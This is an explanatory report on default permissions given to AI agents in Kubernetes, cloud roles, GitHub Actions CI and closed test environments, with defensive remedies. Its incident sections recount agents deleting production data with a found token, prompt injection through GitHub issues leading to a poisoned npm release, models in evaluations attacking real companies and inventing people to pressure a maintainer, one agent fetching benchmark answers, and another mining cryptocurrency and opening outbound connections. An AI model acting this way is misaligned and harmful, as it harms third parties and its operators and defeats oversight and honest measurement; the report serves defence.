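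Some organizations choose stricter settings than the Kubernetes defaults. In a widely used security benchmark, the Center for Internet Security tells operators to turn the seccomp filter on, as described in Tenable's *4.2.14 Ensure that the --seccomp-default parameter is set to true*. Sidero Labs goes further. Its operating system for Kubernetes nodes, Talos Linux, enforces Baseline in every namespace except `kube-system`.

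Choosing Baseline weakens the ease-of-use argument, because that level is designed to accept a minimally specified pod, so a newcomer's first application would still start. The argument about upgrades is also weaker for new clusters, and the Kubernetes project has treated new and upgraded clusters differently before. In response to a vulnerability, version 1.22 removed a network-related permission from the built-in "edit" and "admin" roles in new clusters but left it in place in upgraded ones.

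Kubernetes could introduce Baseline and the system-call filter in the same way. Some things would still break, because teams move old applications to new clusters and some add-ons need access to the host. But those failures would happen during cluster setup, when someone could grant an exception, rather than during an upgrade of a working system. A closed network would be harder to apply everywhere, because it depends on a plugin that not every cluster has and on someone knowing which connections each application needs.

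## What access do cloud platforms give by default?

The test-repair agent may get cloud access from the role of the machine its pod runs on, from a role that a provider's console or toolkit creates, or from API tokens that developers leave in files.

### How a container gets the machine's role

The metadata service gives credentials for the machine's role to any program that can reach the service's address. Containers can often reach that address because they normally send traffic through the machine's network connection. The test-repair agent may therefore be able to use a role that an administrator created for the machine's own tasks, such as downloading container images.

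AWS runs two versions of this service. Version 1 returns credentials after a single plain request, while version 2 requires the program to get a session token first. The token protects against an attack in which an outsider tricks a web application into fetching an internal address. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that modern AWS machines usually use version 2, but AWS doesn't disable version 1 by default.

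Session tokens do little to restrain an agent with a shell, because the agent can request one like any other program. Unit 42 saw this in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, which has a similar metadata service. Where AgentCore runs an agent's application, the lack of session tokens was a weakness because a common web flaw could have exposed the role's credentials. But AgentCore's code interpreter runs whatever code an agent writes, so that code can get the credentials with or without session tokens. In February 2026, AWS made version 2 of the metadata service, which requires session tokens, the only version available to newly deployed agents.

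The hop limit is more useful against an agent in a container. It sets how many network hops the response carrying the session token can travel. Containers are one hop further away than programs running directly on the machine, so a limit of 1 keeps the token from reaching them. Convox's *imds_http_hop_limit*, a page in the deployment platform's documentation, warns that this works only if the machine also refuses version 1 requests.

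| Version 1 | Hop limit | Can a container get the machine's role? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Any | Yes |
| Refused | 2 or more | Yes |
| Refused | 1 | No, unless it shares the machine's network |

AWS's defaults often let containers obtain the machine's role. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, a machine started from an image marked for version 2 gets a hop limit of 2, so its containers can still obtain the role. Account-wide defaults don't affect existing machines and can change whether a new machine refuses version 1, so administrators should check the settings on the machines themselves. Lowering the limit can break software that needs the machine's role from inside a container. AWS's *InstanceMetadataOptions*, which covers a service for building machine images, says container builds need at least two hops when session tokens are mandatory.

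Per-workload identity avoids that problem by giving each Kubernetes service account its own cloud role. A pod exchanges its short-lived service-account token for credentials with only that role's permissions. The test-repair agent could have a role that reads one storage bucket, or no cloud role at all. But on AWS, giving a pod its own role doesn't block its access to the machine's role, so the administrator still has to set the hop limit.

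On Microsoft's Azure, pods that run AI models often call the metadata service in normal operation. *Breached in 86 seconds*, by Microsoft security researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026), reconstructs a breach in which credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious software package arrived in such a pod. The breach required no software flaw or escape from the container. Sharma and Sedai point out that one pod can hold credentials for the cluster, the build system and Azure itself.

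They also found that an attacker's call to the metadata service looks the same as a legitimate one. Alerting on every call would therefore be of little use, and narrowing the identity's permissions would help more. Some of that narrowing should be easy, since Microsoft found that 51% of the workload identities it observed in production were inactive.

### Roles that the provider creates

An AWS machine has no role until someone attaches one, so a person or a tool has to choose its permissions. On August 12, AWS (2026) released IAM role manager, a feature that creates a role and chooses its permissions when a user sets up a supported service in the web console.

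Role manager is off by default in most accounts, according to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*. It is on by default in accounts opened through what AWS calls its "new AWS experience", and customers with these accounts can't turn it off until they activate advanced features. These customers often have the least experience of setting up roles.

Some of the resulting roles are narrow. If a user sets up a rule that sends events to a queue, role manager grants only the permissions needed to deliver them. But AWS can't predict what a user's own code will do, so when a user creates a function in Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on demand, role manager gives the function a policy called PowerUserAccess. AWS says this policy grants access to AWS services but not the ability to manage IAM, the organisation or account settings.

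An agent that runs code through such a function could read the company's stored files or delete its databases, though it couldn't use the policy to make itself an administrator. The function probably needs very little of this access, judging by the applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured.

AWS defends the default by arguing that people can build something before they learn IAM, then narrow the code's role once they know what the code does. In a new account with no data, a broad role can't do much damage. But the role may still be just as broad after the account fills with customer records.

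AWS recommends disabling role manager and narrowing its roles before an application goes into production. Disabling it doesn't change the roles it has already created, so someone still has to edit each one. AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, logs each of them under the event name `AcquireRole`, so administrators can find them. An organisation can also block the feature across its accounts.

### Roles on hosted agent platforms

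Hosted platforms must give each agent an identity before it can act in the customer's account. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* explains that all code inside an AgentCore agent or code interpreter acts under the role attached to it. If a developer using AWS's starter toolkit doesn't name a role, the toolkit creates one. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* describes the benefit as "instant setup".

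In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that these generated roles extended across the whole AWS account, well beyond the agent's own resources.

| What the generated role allowed | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and changing any agent's memory | One agent can see or alter what another has stored about its conversations | Allow only the agent's own memory |
| Using any code interpreter | The agent can run code under an interpreter's role, which may be broader than its own | Name one interpreter and give it a narrow role |
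| Downloading any container image | The agent can read other teams' source code and any secrets stored with it | Allow only the agent's own image repository |
| Starting any other agent | The agent can get a more privileged agent to act for it | List the agents it needs to call |

An agent could read another agent's memory only if it knew that memory's identifier. This offered little protection, because Unit 42 found such an identifier in a container image that the same role could download.

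AWS told Unit 42 that the generated roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation, but developers who don't read the warning still get the role. AWS now recommends a newer command-line tool, but in mid-2026 AWS was warning that this tool's policies, too, were meant for development and testing.

The current sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* is narrower. It leaves out access to other agents, their memories and code interpreters, but it still lets an agent download every container image in the account. Developers can fix this by naming a single repository, which is also the starter toolkit's advice for production. If role manager is on, AgentCore attaches a role automatically, so developers should check that one too.

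In November 2026, AWS also began letting administrators set organisation-wide limits on access to AgentCore resources, according to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A central team can therefore restrict what a generated role can access, even if the developers who created it never narrow its permissions.

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, found a similar problem in Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for hosting agents. Each agent ran with the identity of a service agent, a service account that Google manages for the customer. By default, that account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. The agent's code could obtain the account's credentials from the metadata service and use them outside the agent.

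The credentials also gave Unit 42 access to private container images belonging to Google. The credentials' OAuth scopes, which limit the Google services a token can be used with, included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. However, the account couldn't read a company's mail or files without a further permission, which Google didn't grant by default. Unit 42 criticises the broad scopes but acknowledges that the missing permission was an effective barrier.

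Google changed how it deploys agents and revised its documentation to explain which accounts they use. It confirmed that the service agent couldn't alter Google's production images, which would have been a much more serious problem. Google also advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. This is the main remedy, and customers still have to apply it themselves.

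A service agent with broad permissions can be a risk even when the hosted agent behaves well. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found in *Double Agent* that default configurations in Vertex AI let users with few permissions take on the more powerful roles of service agents. Customers therefore need to restrict who can configure or use a hosted agent, as well as what the agent can do.

Unit 42 tested agents it deployed itself, and it doesn't report that anyone used these permissions against a customer. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also sells products that guard against such attacks. Still, AWS agreed that its generated roles were too broad, and the Vertex AI permissions appeared in Google's documentation. Unit 42's scenarios start with an attacker who has compromised an agent or deployed a malicious one. A coding agent could also use the same permissions by mistake.

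### The PocketOS deletion

A copied API token works from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it, and many tokens last for months or years. Developers often keep them in files on their laptops, where a coding agent can find them.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost access to its production database this way on April 24, 2026. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the code editor Cursor. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

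The agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production data. The agent used it to delete the production volume in nine seconds, which appeared to remove the backups as well.

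The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing reservations from payment records and emails. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered the data.

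Railway's API worked as designed when the agent deleted the volume, and no break-in was needed. Crane was entitled to delete the volume, but a token with narrower permissions might have stopped the agent from doing so.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root" and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens already existed, but acknowledged that Railway's interface didn't make the choice clear. He wrote that the easiest option gave the token more access than the work required.

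Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of token users can create in the dashboard. An account token can do anything its owner can, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment, such as staging or production. These limits restrict where a token works, and the page lists no token that can only manage domains. A project token for staging would have protected the production database. But Crane may have needed to manage domains in production, and a token for that environment might still have allowed the deletion. So his complaint seems partly right, even though Railway did offer narrower tokens.

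Railway's main fix, announced on May 1, was to give users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API (Railway, 2026). The web dashboard already had this delay, but the API used to delete volumes immediately. The change helps whether the mistake comes from an agent, a script or a person. It wouldn't help if an agent used a broad token to copy customer data to the wrong place, since nobody can undo a disclosure.

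Railway also has a file-deletion command that does not run when an AI agent invokes it. This is a weaker protection than a limit built into the token, which would apply whichever tool the agent used. An agent that can't use the command may have other ways to delete the same data. In the PocketOS case, the agent contacted the API directly.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but they didn't prevent the deletion. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible account that doesn't match what led to its decision. Crane's conclusion doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits.

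### The Kiro outage

Amazon has had a public dispute over whether to blame an AI agent or the access it had for an outage in December 2025. AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, reportedly for about 13 hours (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1442*).

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. Citing people familiar with the incident, the newspaper claimed that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create" the environment, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

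Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that someone had misconfigured a role and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the outage affected only one service in one region, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident. A spokesperson told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. On Amazon's account, a local mistake caused the outage, rather than a permissive default in Kiro.

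Amazon is right that access mattered, because Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment if the role hadn't allowed it. But Amazon's statement doesn't address what Kiro did with that access. If the newspaper's account is correct, the agent also made a poor decision, and an engineer with the same role might have chosen a less drastic repair. The outage would then have required both the broad role and the agent's decision, so both could be to blame.

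The same is true of the PocketOS deletion, and Abdelwahab accepts more of this than Amazon does. He says the token was too broad, but also that agents act on their interpretation of a task, which can drift from what the user wanted. Railway had designed its API for people and scripts whose purpose was clearer.

Amazon's reply is more convincing as advice about what to fix. An operator can narrow a role today, but can't be sure that an agent won't try to delete something again. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which adds a check by a second person whether the first is using an agent or working by hand.

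## What can an agent do in a build pipeline by default?

In a GitHub CI job with default settings, the test-repair agent can read the repository, connect to any address on the internet, and often access every credential in the job. In many older repositories it can also change the code. If the job starts whenever someone opens an issue, a stranger can write part of the agent's input.

### Why CI jobs hold so much access

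In GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI system, a team defines its jobs in workflow files stored in the repository with the code. When a chosen event occurs, such as a push of new code, GitHub starts the job on a machine called a runner and gives it a token for the repository. A typical job copies the code onto the runner, downloads the libraries it needs, and builds and tests it. A release job also publishes the built software, which requires a key for a package registry or a cloud account.

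Testing code means running it, along with any libraries it uses. A release job therefore runs code written by many people on a machine that holds keys most of them don't have. Houwing (2026) reports in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that GitHub Actions now runs about 71 million jobs a day and that many of its early defaults favoured ease of use over security.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes everything in a job as running in one "trust domain" by default. Keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the runner can read. GitHub considers this useful for ordinary automation, because the steps can easily share tools and data and a team has fixed them in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it may use a key that the team meant for a different step.

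### What the job can reach

Administrators can set the job token's default permissions to permissive or restricted, according to GitHub's *Automatic token authentication*. A permissive token can write to almost everything in the repository, including its code and issues. If the test-repair agent only has to explain a failure, the workflow's author can limit the job's token to reading the code.

A job with a write token may also be able to approve pull requests (proposals to merge a change). In 2022, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators prevent this, but Houwing notes that GitHub left approval allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. An agent in a repository that keeps this default could approve a colleague's change and so satisfy a rule meant to require a person's review.

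Teams store publishing keys and passwords as secrets, and each workflow names the ones it uses. In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that secrets belong to a whole repository or organisation, which makes them hard to use safely. It planned to let teams limit a secret to one branch or workflow. Until then, the simplest remedy is to run the agent in a job that names no secrets. GitHub hides secret values in a job's logs, but any code in the job can print a value in another form, so this offers little protection.

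GitHub's standard checkout step, which copies a repository onto the runner, has long saved the job token to disk by default so that later steps can run Git commands without logging in. An agent that lists the runner's files can find it. The token can outlast the runner if a later step publishes the whole working folder as a build result. Houwing recounts that in 2024 Unit 42 found tokens in the published build results of projects owned by Google, Microsoft and AWS. Workflow authors can tell checkout not to save the token.

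Jobs also share a cache, which saves them from downloading the same libraries every time. Until June 2026, GitHub let every job write to it, including jobs that strangers could start. A job with few permissions could therefore leave altered files in the cache, and a release job could later load them and run them with access to its secrets. Attackers used a shared cache this way in December 2024 to put a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library.

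GitHub has since made the main branch's cache read-only for jobs that outsiders can start (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Jobs that start on a push or a schedule can still write to it, so an agent that runs every night could affect a release job through the cache. Whoever writes the agent's workflow should make its cache access read-only too.

GitHub-hosted runners don't restrict outgoing traffic by default. An agent that finds a key can send it anywhere, and can download packages from any source. Since 2024, customers have been able to put these runners in a private Azure network and apply their own outbound rules (GitHub, 2024). GitHub is also building a firewall that runs outside the runner, so that an agent with root access inside couldn't change it. In July 2026, the firewall was in technical preview and, according to GitHub, only logged traffic.

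Some teams run jobs on their own machines to save money or to reach internal systems. GitHub's hosted runners start fresh for each job, but a team's own machine normally keeps its files and installed programs from one job to the next. If the test-repair agent replaces a build tool to get a test to pass, a later release job may use the altered tool. The machine may also have a cloud role or a connection to the company's internal network. For jobs that outsiders can start, GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* advises using runners that aren't reused and can't reach internal resources, which is also sensible for any job that runs an agent.

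GitLab, another widely used platform for code and CI, gives each job a token with the permissions of the person who started the job, within certain limits. The same agent can therefore do more in a job started by a senior maintainer. GitLab also passes a project's stored variables to every job by default, whereas GitHub passes a secret only to jobs whose workflow names it. GitLab users can mark a variable as protected to keep it out of jobs on unprotected branches.

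### Which events let strangers in

In November 2026, two security developers at the Python Software Foundation warned that some GitHub events "let a stranger on the internet start a workflow" that may have access to secrets (Slashdot, *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'*, 2026). The table shows what a job in a public repository gets for each main event. A fork is another person's copy of the repository.

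| Event | Who can cause it | Workflow file that runs | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| `push` | People with write access | The team's | Job token and secrets |
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone | The outsider's version | Read-only token, no other secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | The team's | Job token and secrets |
| A new issue or comment | Anyone | The team's | Job token and secrets |
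| `workflow_run`, which follows another job | Whoever started the earlier job | The team's | Job token and secrets |

GitHub gives `pull_request_target` more access because the job runs only the team's own code by default. Its intended uses include labelling and commenting on an outsider's pull request. Some workflows also fetch and run the outsider's code, often because the team wants to test a change that needs a private package registry. That code can then use the team's secrets.

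In June, GitHub (2026) changed checkout so that it no longer fetches a fork's code in these jobs unless the workflow's author explicitly allows it. The change doesn't cover code that a job fetches with other tools, or jobs that start from a comment. These gaps matter more with an agent. A conventional workflow fetches code only where its author wrote a step for it, but an agent with a shell may fetch a pull request on its own when someone asks it to find out why the tests fail.

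GitHub also decided to block `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories from December 2 (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Owners can still allow the event for particular workflows. The block doesn't apply to private repositories or to jobs started by issues and comments, so an agent that sorts new issues will keep working with whatever access its job has.

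By default, everyone with write access to a repository can start workflows. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let an organisation limit which people and apps, including GitHub's own Copilot agent, can start workflows and which events can trigger them.

### What changes when an agent reads the text

An ordinary job triggered by a new issue treats the issue's text as data, for example by adding a label if it finds the word "crash". A badly written workflow can let the text run as a command, but its author can prevent this by handling the text correctly. Agents have no equivalent fix, because the model has to read the text to do its work and can't reliably tell a description of a bug from an instruction addressed to it. Putting instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them, is called prompt injection.

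A stranger who only has permission to open an issue can get an agent to use the job's token and keys. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, but here the stranger only has to describe a goal, and the agent can find the key itself.

In late 2025, the security company Aikido found this weakness in CI jobs that used popular agents such as Gemini CLI, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Those companies had a vulnerable setup, but the figure doesn't show that anyone attacked them. Aikido sells tools that look for such problems, but Google accepted the finding for its own Gemini CLI repository, where an agent read outsiders' text in a job that held credentials, and fixed it within four days. Daelman told CyberScoop that Gemini was "not an isolated case", because the underlying problem lies in how most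 models work.

An attack on Cline, a popular coding agent, caused more harm. Cline's maintainers used another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort new issues. That agent could run shell commands and edit files, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Anthropic's tool for running Claude in GitHub jobs normally responds only to people with write access, so the maintainers had themselves allowed other users to start the agent.

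The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the weakness on February 9, 2026. Eight days later, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The attacker reportedly used the issue-sorting agent and the shared cache to obtain a key for publishing on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines without asking.

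The release had about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Fewer developers may have been affected than that title suggests, since one person or automated job can download a package several times. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline revoked the key and deprecated the release that day, and that Cline said OpenClaw wasn't malicious.

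Several permissions had to line up for this attack, so Cline could have stopped it in several places.

| Permission | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | A stranger supplied its instructions | Respond only to people with write access |
| The agent had a shell and could edit files | It could do far more than sort issues | Give it only the ability to read issues and suggest labels |
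| The job could write to a shared cache | It could affect the release job | Make the cache read-only |
| A stored npm key allowed publishing | Anyone with a copy could release a new version | Use a short-lived identity that npm checks at each release |

The shared cache was a GitHub default. GitHub's June change should now prevent that step, since anyone can open an issue. The agent's broad tools and open access were local choices that teams can still make.

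Restricting the job token's permissions alone might not have protected Cline. Khan showed in 2024 that an attacker can damage a release through the cache even if the first job has a read-only token and no secrets. In May 2026, npm added an optional check that holds a new release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. This would help even if an agent or attacker obtained the publishing key.

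### Letting the agent read and another job write

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available on October 28, 2026, applies many of these restrictions by default. GitHub designed it assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

| | Ordinary job | Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Any process on the runner can read them | They stay outside the agent's container |
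| Outgoing traffic | Any address | Only addresses on a list |
| Changes to the repository | Immediate, if the token allows them | Checked after the agent stops |
| Pull requests from forks | The job can run, with a read-only token | The agent doesn't run |

The agent runs in its own container and can read the repository but can't write to it. Requests to the company that runs its model require a key, so a separate program holds the key and forwards the agent's requests. Another program does the same for the agent's tools. If someone tricks the agent into searching for these keys, it shouldn't find them.

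The agent must submit a request to change anything on GitHub. After the agent stops, a separate job checks whether the workflow's author allowed that kind of change and whether the agent has requested too many changes. The job also removes secrets and can remove web addresses. In the running example, the test-repair agent would edit its own copy of the code, run the test and ask to open one pull request. If the job opens the pull request with the job token, the repository's tests won't run on it until someone with write access approves them. RunsOn dates this rule to June 2026.

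These checks can't show whether the repair is good. If the agent made the test pass by deleting the part that failed, its pull request could satisfy every rule, so a person still has to read it. The checks ensure that a mistake or a hostile instruction produces a proposal that someone can reject.

GitHub also lets the agent read the runner's file system, except for selected folders, which it covers with empty ones. Coding agents need many compilers and other tools, and installing them again inside the container would have required more network access. Giving the agent this much file access works against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, since it can read any file that nobody thought to hide. The firewall limits the damage if GitHub or a customer fails to hide a sensitive file.

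The security company Noma showed in July 2026 that a customer can undo much of this protection. In its demonstration, called GitLost, a public issue steered an agent that could read the organisation's private repositories and post public comments. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* attributes the danger to that combination. According to GitHub, agentic workflows can't read other repositories by default, so someone had to supply a token that allowed it. The agent could then leak private information in a comment that the workflow allowed, without writing to a repository or contacting a forbidden address.

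An agent that takes instructions from the public and can also publish should have no access to private data. A team could use one agent to answer public issues and another, which only staff can start, to work across private repositories.

Teams can build a similar arrangement from ordinary jobs. The agent's job gets a read-only token and no access to release secrets, and it saves its proposed change as a file. A second job, without an agent, checks the file and opens the pull request. The second job must treat the file as untrusted and never run it, or the agent's code will get the write access that the team took away.

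Many teams will probably keep running agents in ordinary jobs because it takes less work. In 2026, GitHub let developers run its Copilot command-line agent in these jobs with the built-in job token, so they no longer have to store a long-lived personal token. The agent still shares the runner with everything else in the job, and the job's author has to add the other restrictions by hand.

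## Why could agents in closed test environments reach the internet?

In most of the incidents that AI developers and testers disclosed in summer 2026, the agents could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environments. Someone had left the network open by mistake, or had allowed access to a site that offered more than the testers intended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had opened the network on purpose.

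### Open, blocked or limited to a list

Operators can allow outgoing traffic (egress) from an environment, block it, or limit it to an approved list of destinations. Docker containers, Kubernetes pods and GitHub-hosted runners allow it by default.

Testers can rarely block every outside connection, because the agent usually has to contact a model on the developer's servers. In guidance for outside testers, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allows a test environment one outside connection, to the model's API. The API keys stay outside the environment.

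A list of allowed sites suits tasks that need a few outside services. The test-repair agent, for example, might need one package registry. But a simple list restricts which sites the agent can reach, not what it does there. A public registry accepts uploads as well as downloads. GitHub hosts libraries, but it also hosts other people's projects and lets anyone with an account post comments and propose changes. If a team allows GitHub so that an agent can install a library, the agent may also be able to look up the answers to its test or publish the team's source code.

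A package proxy, which fetches software for the agent, can narrow this access by refusing uploads. But the proxy needs an internet connection, and a flaw in the proxy can give the agent that connection too. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how this happened in the July intrusion.

### What the operators believed

The table compares the network each operator thought it had with the one the agents found. Irregular builds test environments for AI developers, and Frontier Security is a US testing company. ROME is a model that Alibaba was training, rather than testing, when its agent reached the internet.

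| Case | What the operators believed | Actual setting | Origin of the access | How they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | No internet access | Open | Mistake | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| AISI's tests of seven models | Internet access, for downloading tools | Open | Deliberate grant | Security monitoring flagged unusual traffic |
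| Frontier's test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | No outside access | A list that included GitHub | An overly broad list | Frontier found it during testing |
| Alibaba's training of ROME | The agent would stay in its sandbox | Some outgoing connections worked | Unclear | A firewall raised alerts |

### Irregular's open network

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's machines and find hidden information. In the prompt, Anthropic told the agent that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet, and neither company knew, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

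In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and broke into that company instead. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the target was real.

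Anthropic found these cases in late July by searching 141,006 past runs, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything. The search missed a fourth case, a January intrusion that went unrecognised until August, when Anthropic found it while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

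The same environment affected two of Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Meta's case is the least documented. When EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) appeared that month, Meta hadn't released the full retrospective it had promised or confirmed a press report that the model altered the victim's internal systems.

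Anthropic and OpenAI both blame a misconfiguration, but neither says which setting was wrong. Someone may have opened a normally closed network by mistake, or the network may have been open by default, with everyone assuming that someone else had closed it. Only the second would be a permissive default. A test connection from inside the environment would have revealed either problem before the first run.

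Irregular's own account leaves much unexplained. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular gave no total number of incidents. It also quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found three different explanations for the matching company name: an oversight, an obscure domain that the review missed, and the chance that someone registers a domain after a test is designed. Irregular's proposal to keep rechecking its environments would directly address only the last.

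Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It now asks outside testers to run evaluations without internet access by default, to verify this before each one, and to use a monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds. In a security effort that began in April, Anthropic had set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but this did not protect the partner's machines, where the agents were running. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by other companies.

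### AISI's deliberate grant

AISI wanted to measure what models could do with the resources of a human attacker, so it gave them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. It ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

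In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The team noticed it through general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself.

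AISI meant the agents to use the internet to download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems that were off limits, but it didn't say what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The network setting didn't limit them to downloads.

AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. LeMay and colleagues warned in 2012 about assumptions that become outdated in this way. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks. It will also require staff to justify internet access instead of treating it as "a default", which suggests that granting access had become routine.

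### Kimi K3 and the allowed list

Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on defensive security tasks. The agent found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's own repository and searched it for the solutions. It attacked nobody, but because it had looked for the answers, its score no longer measured its skill.

EDRM reports that an allowlist meant for package maintenance had left GitHub reachable from Kimi K3's test sandbox. Frontier clarified on August 8 that the sandbox had blocked most of the web. Early coverage, including The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), had described an escape to the open internet.

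Frontier had built the environment with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and described the access as a leak in the sandbox. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users must configure Inspect themselves. AISI's objection is reasonable, since a testing company should check its own network. But Frontier hadn't meant to allow internet access, and a user can easily approve a list of package sources without considering what else those sites host.

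Frontier now recommends blocking traffic by default, allowing as few connections as possible, and reviewing what the model did as well as its answer. Even an allowlist containing only GitHub would have failed here. A private copy of the required packages would have avoided the problem if it didn't include the benchmark.

### ROME's outgoing connections

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes how Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers. The team first suspected misconfigured egress controls or an intruder. But the violations continued, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

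The agent had opened a connection from the server to an outside machine, which could allow remote access to the server. It had also used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. None of the tasks asked for or required either action. A firewall that only blocks incoming connections doesn't prevent this kind of remote access, because the connection starts from inside the network.

In response, the team created training tasks with hidden security pitfalls, along with examples of how to complete them safely. The paper's account of the incident doesn't state which outgoing connections the sandbox was supposed to permit, or whether the team later restricted them further. It's therefore hard to tell whether the agent got around a restriction or used network access that nobody had blocked.

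### Was it the configuration or the models?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) This explains why models from three competing developers all attacked outsiders from Irregular's test environment. The agents used an open path to the internet, so closing it would very probably have prevented every one of those attacks.

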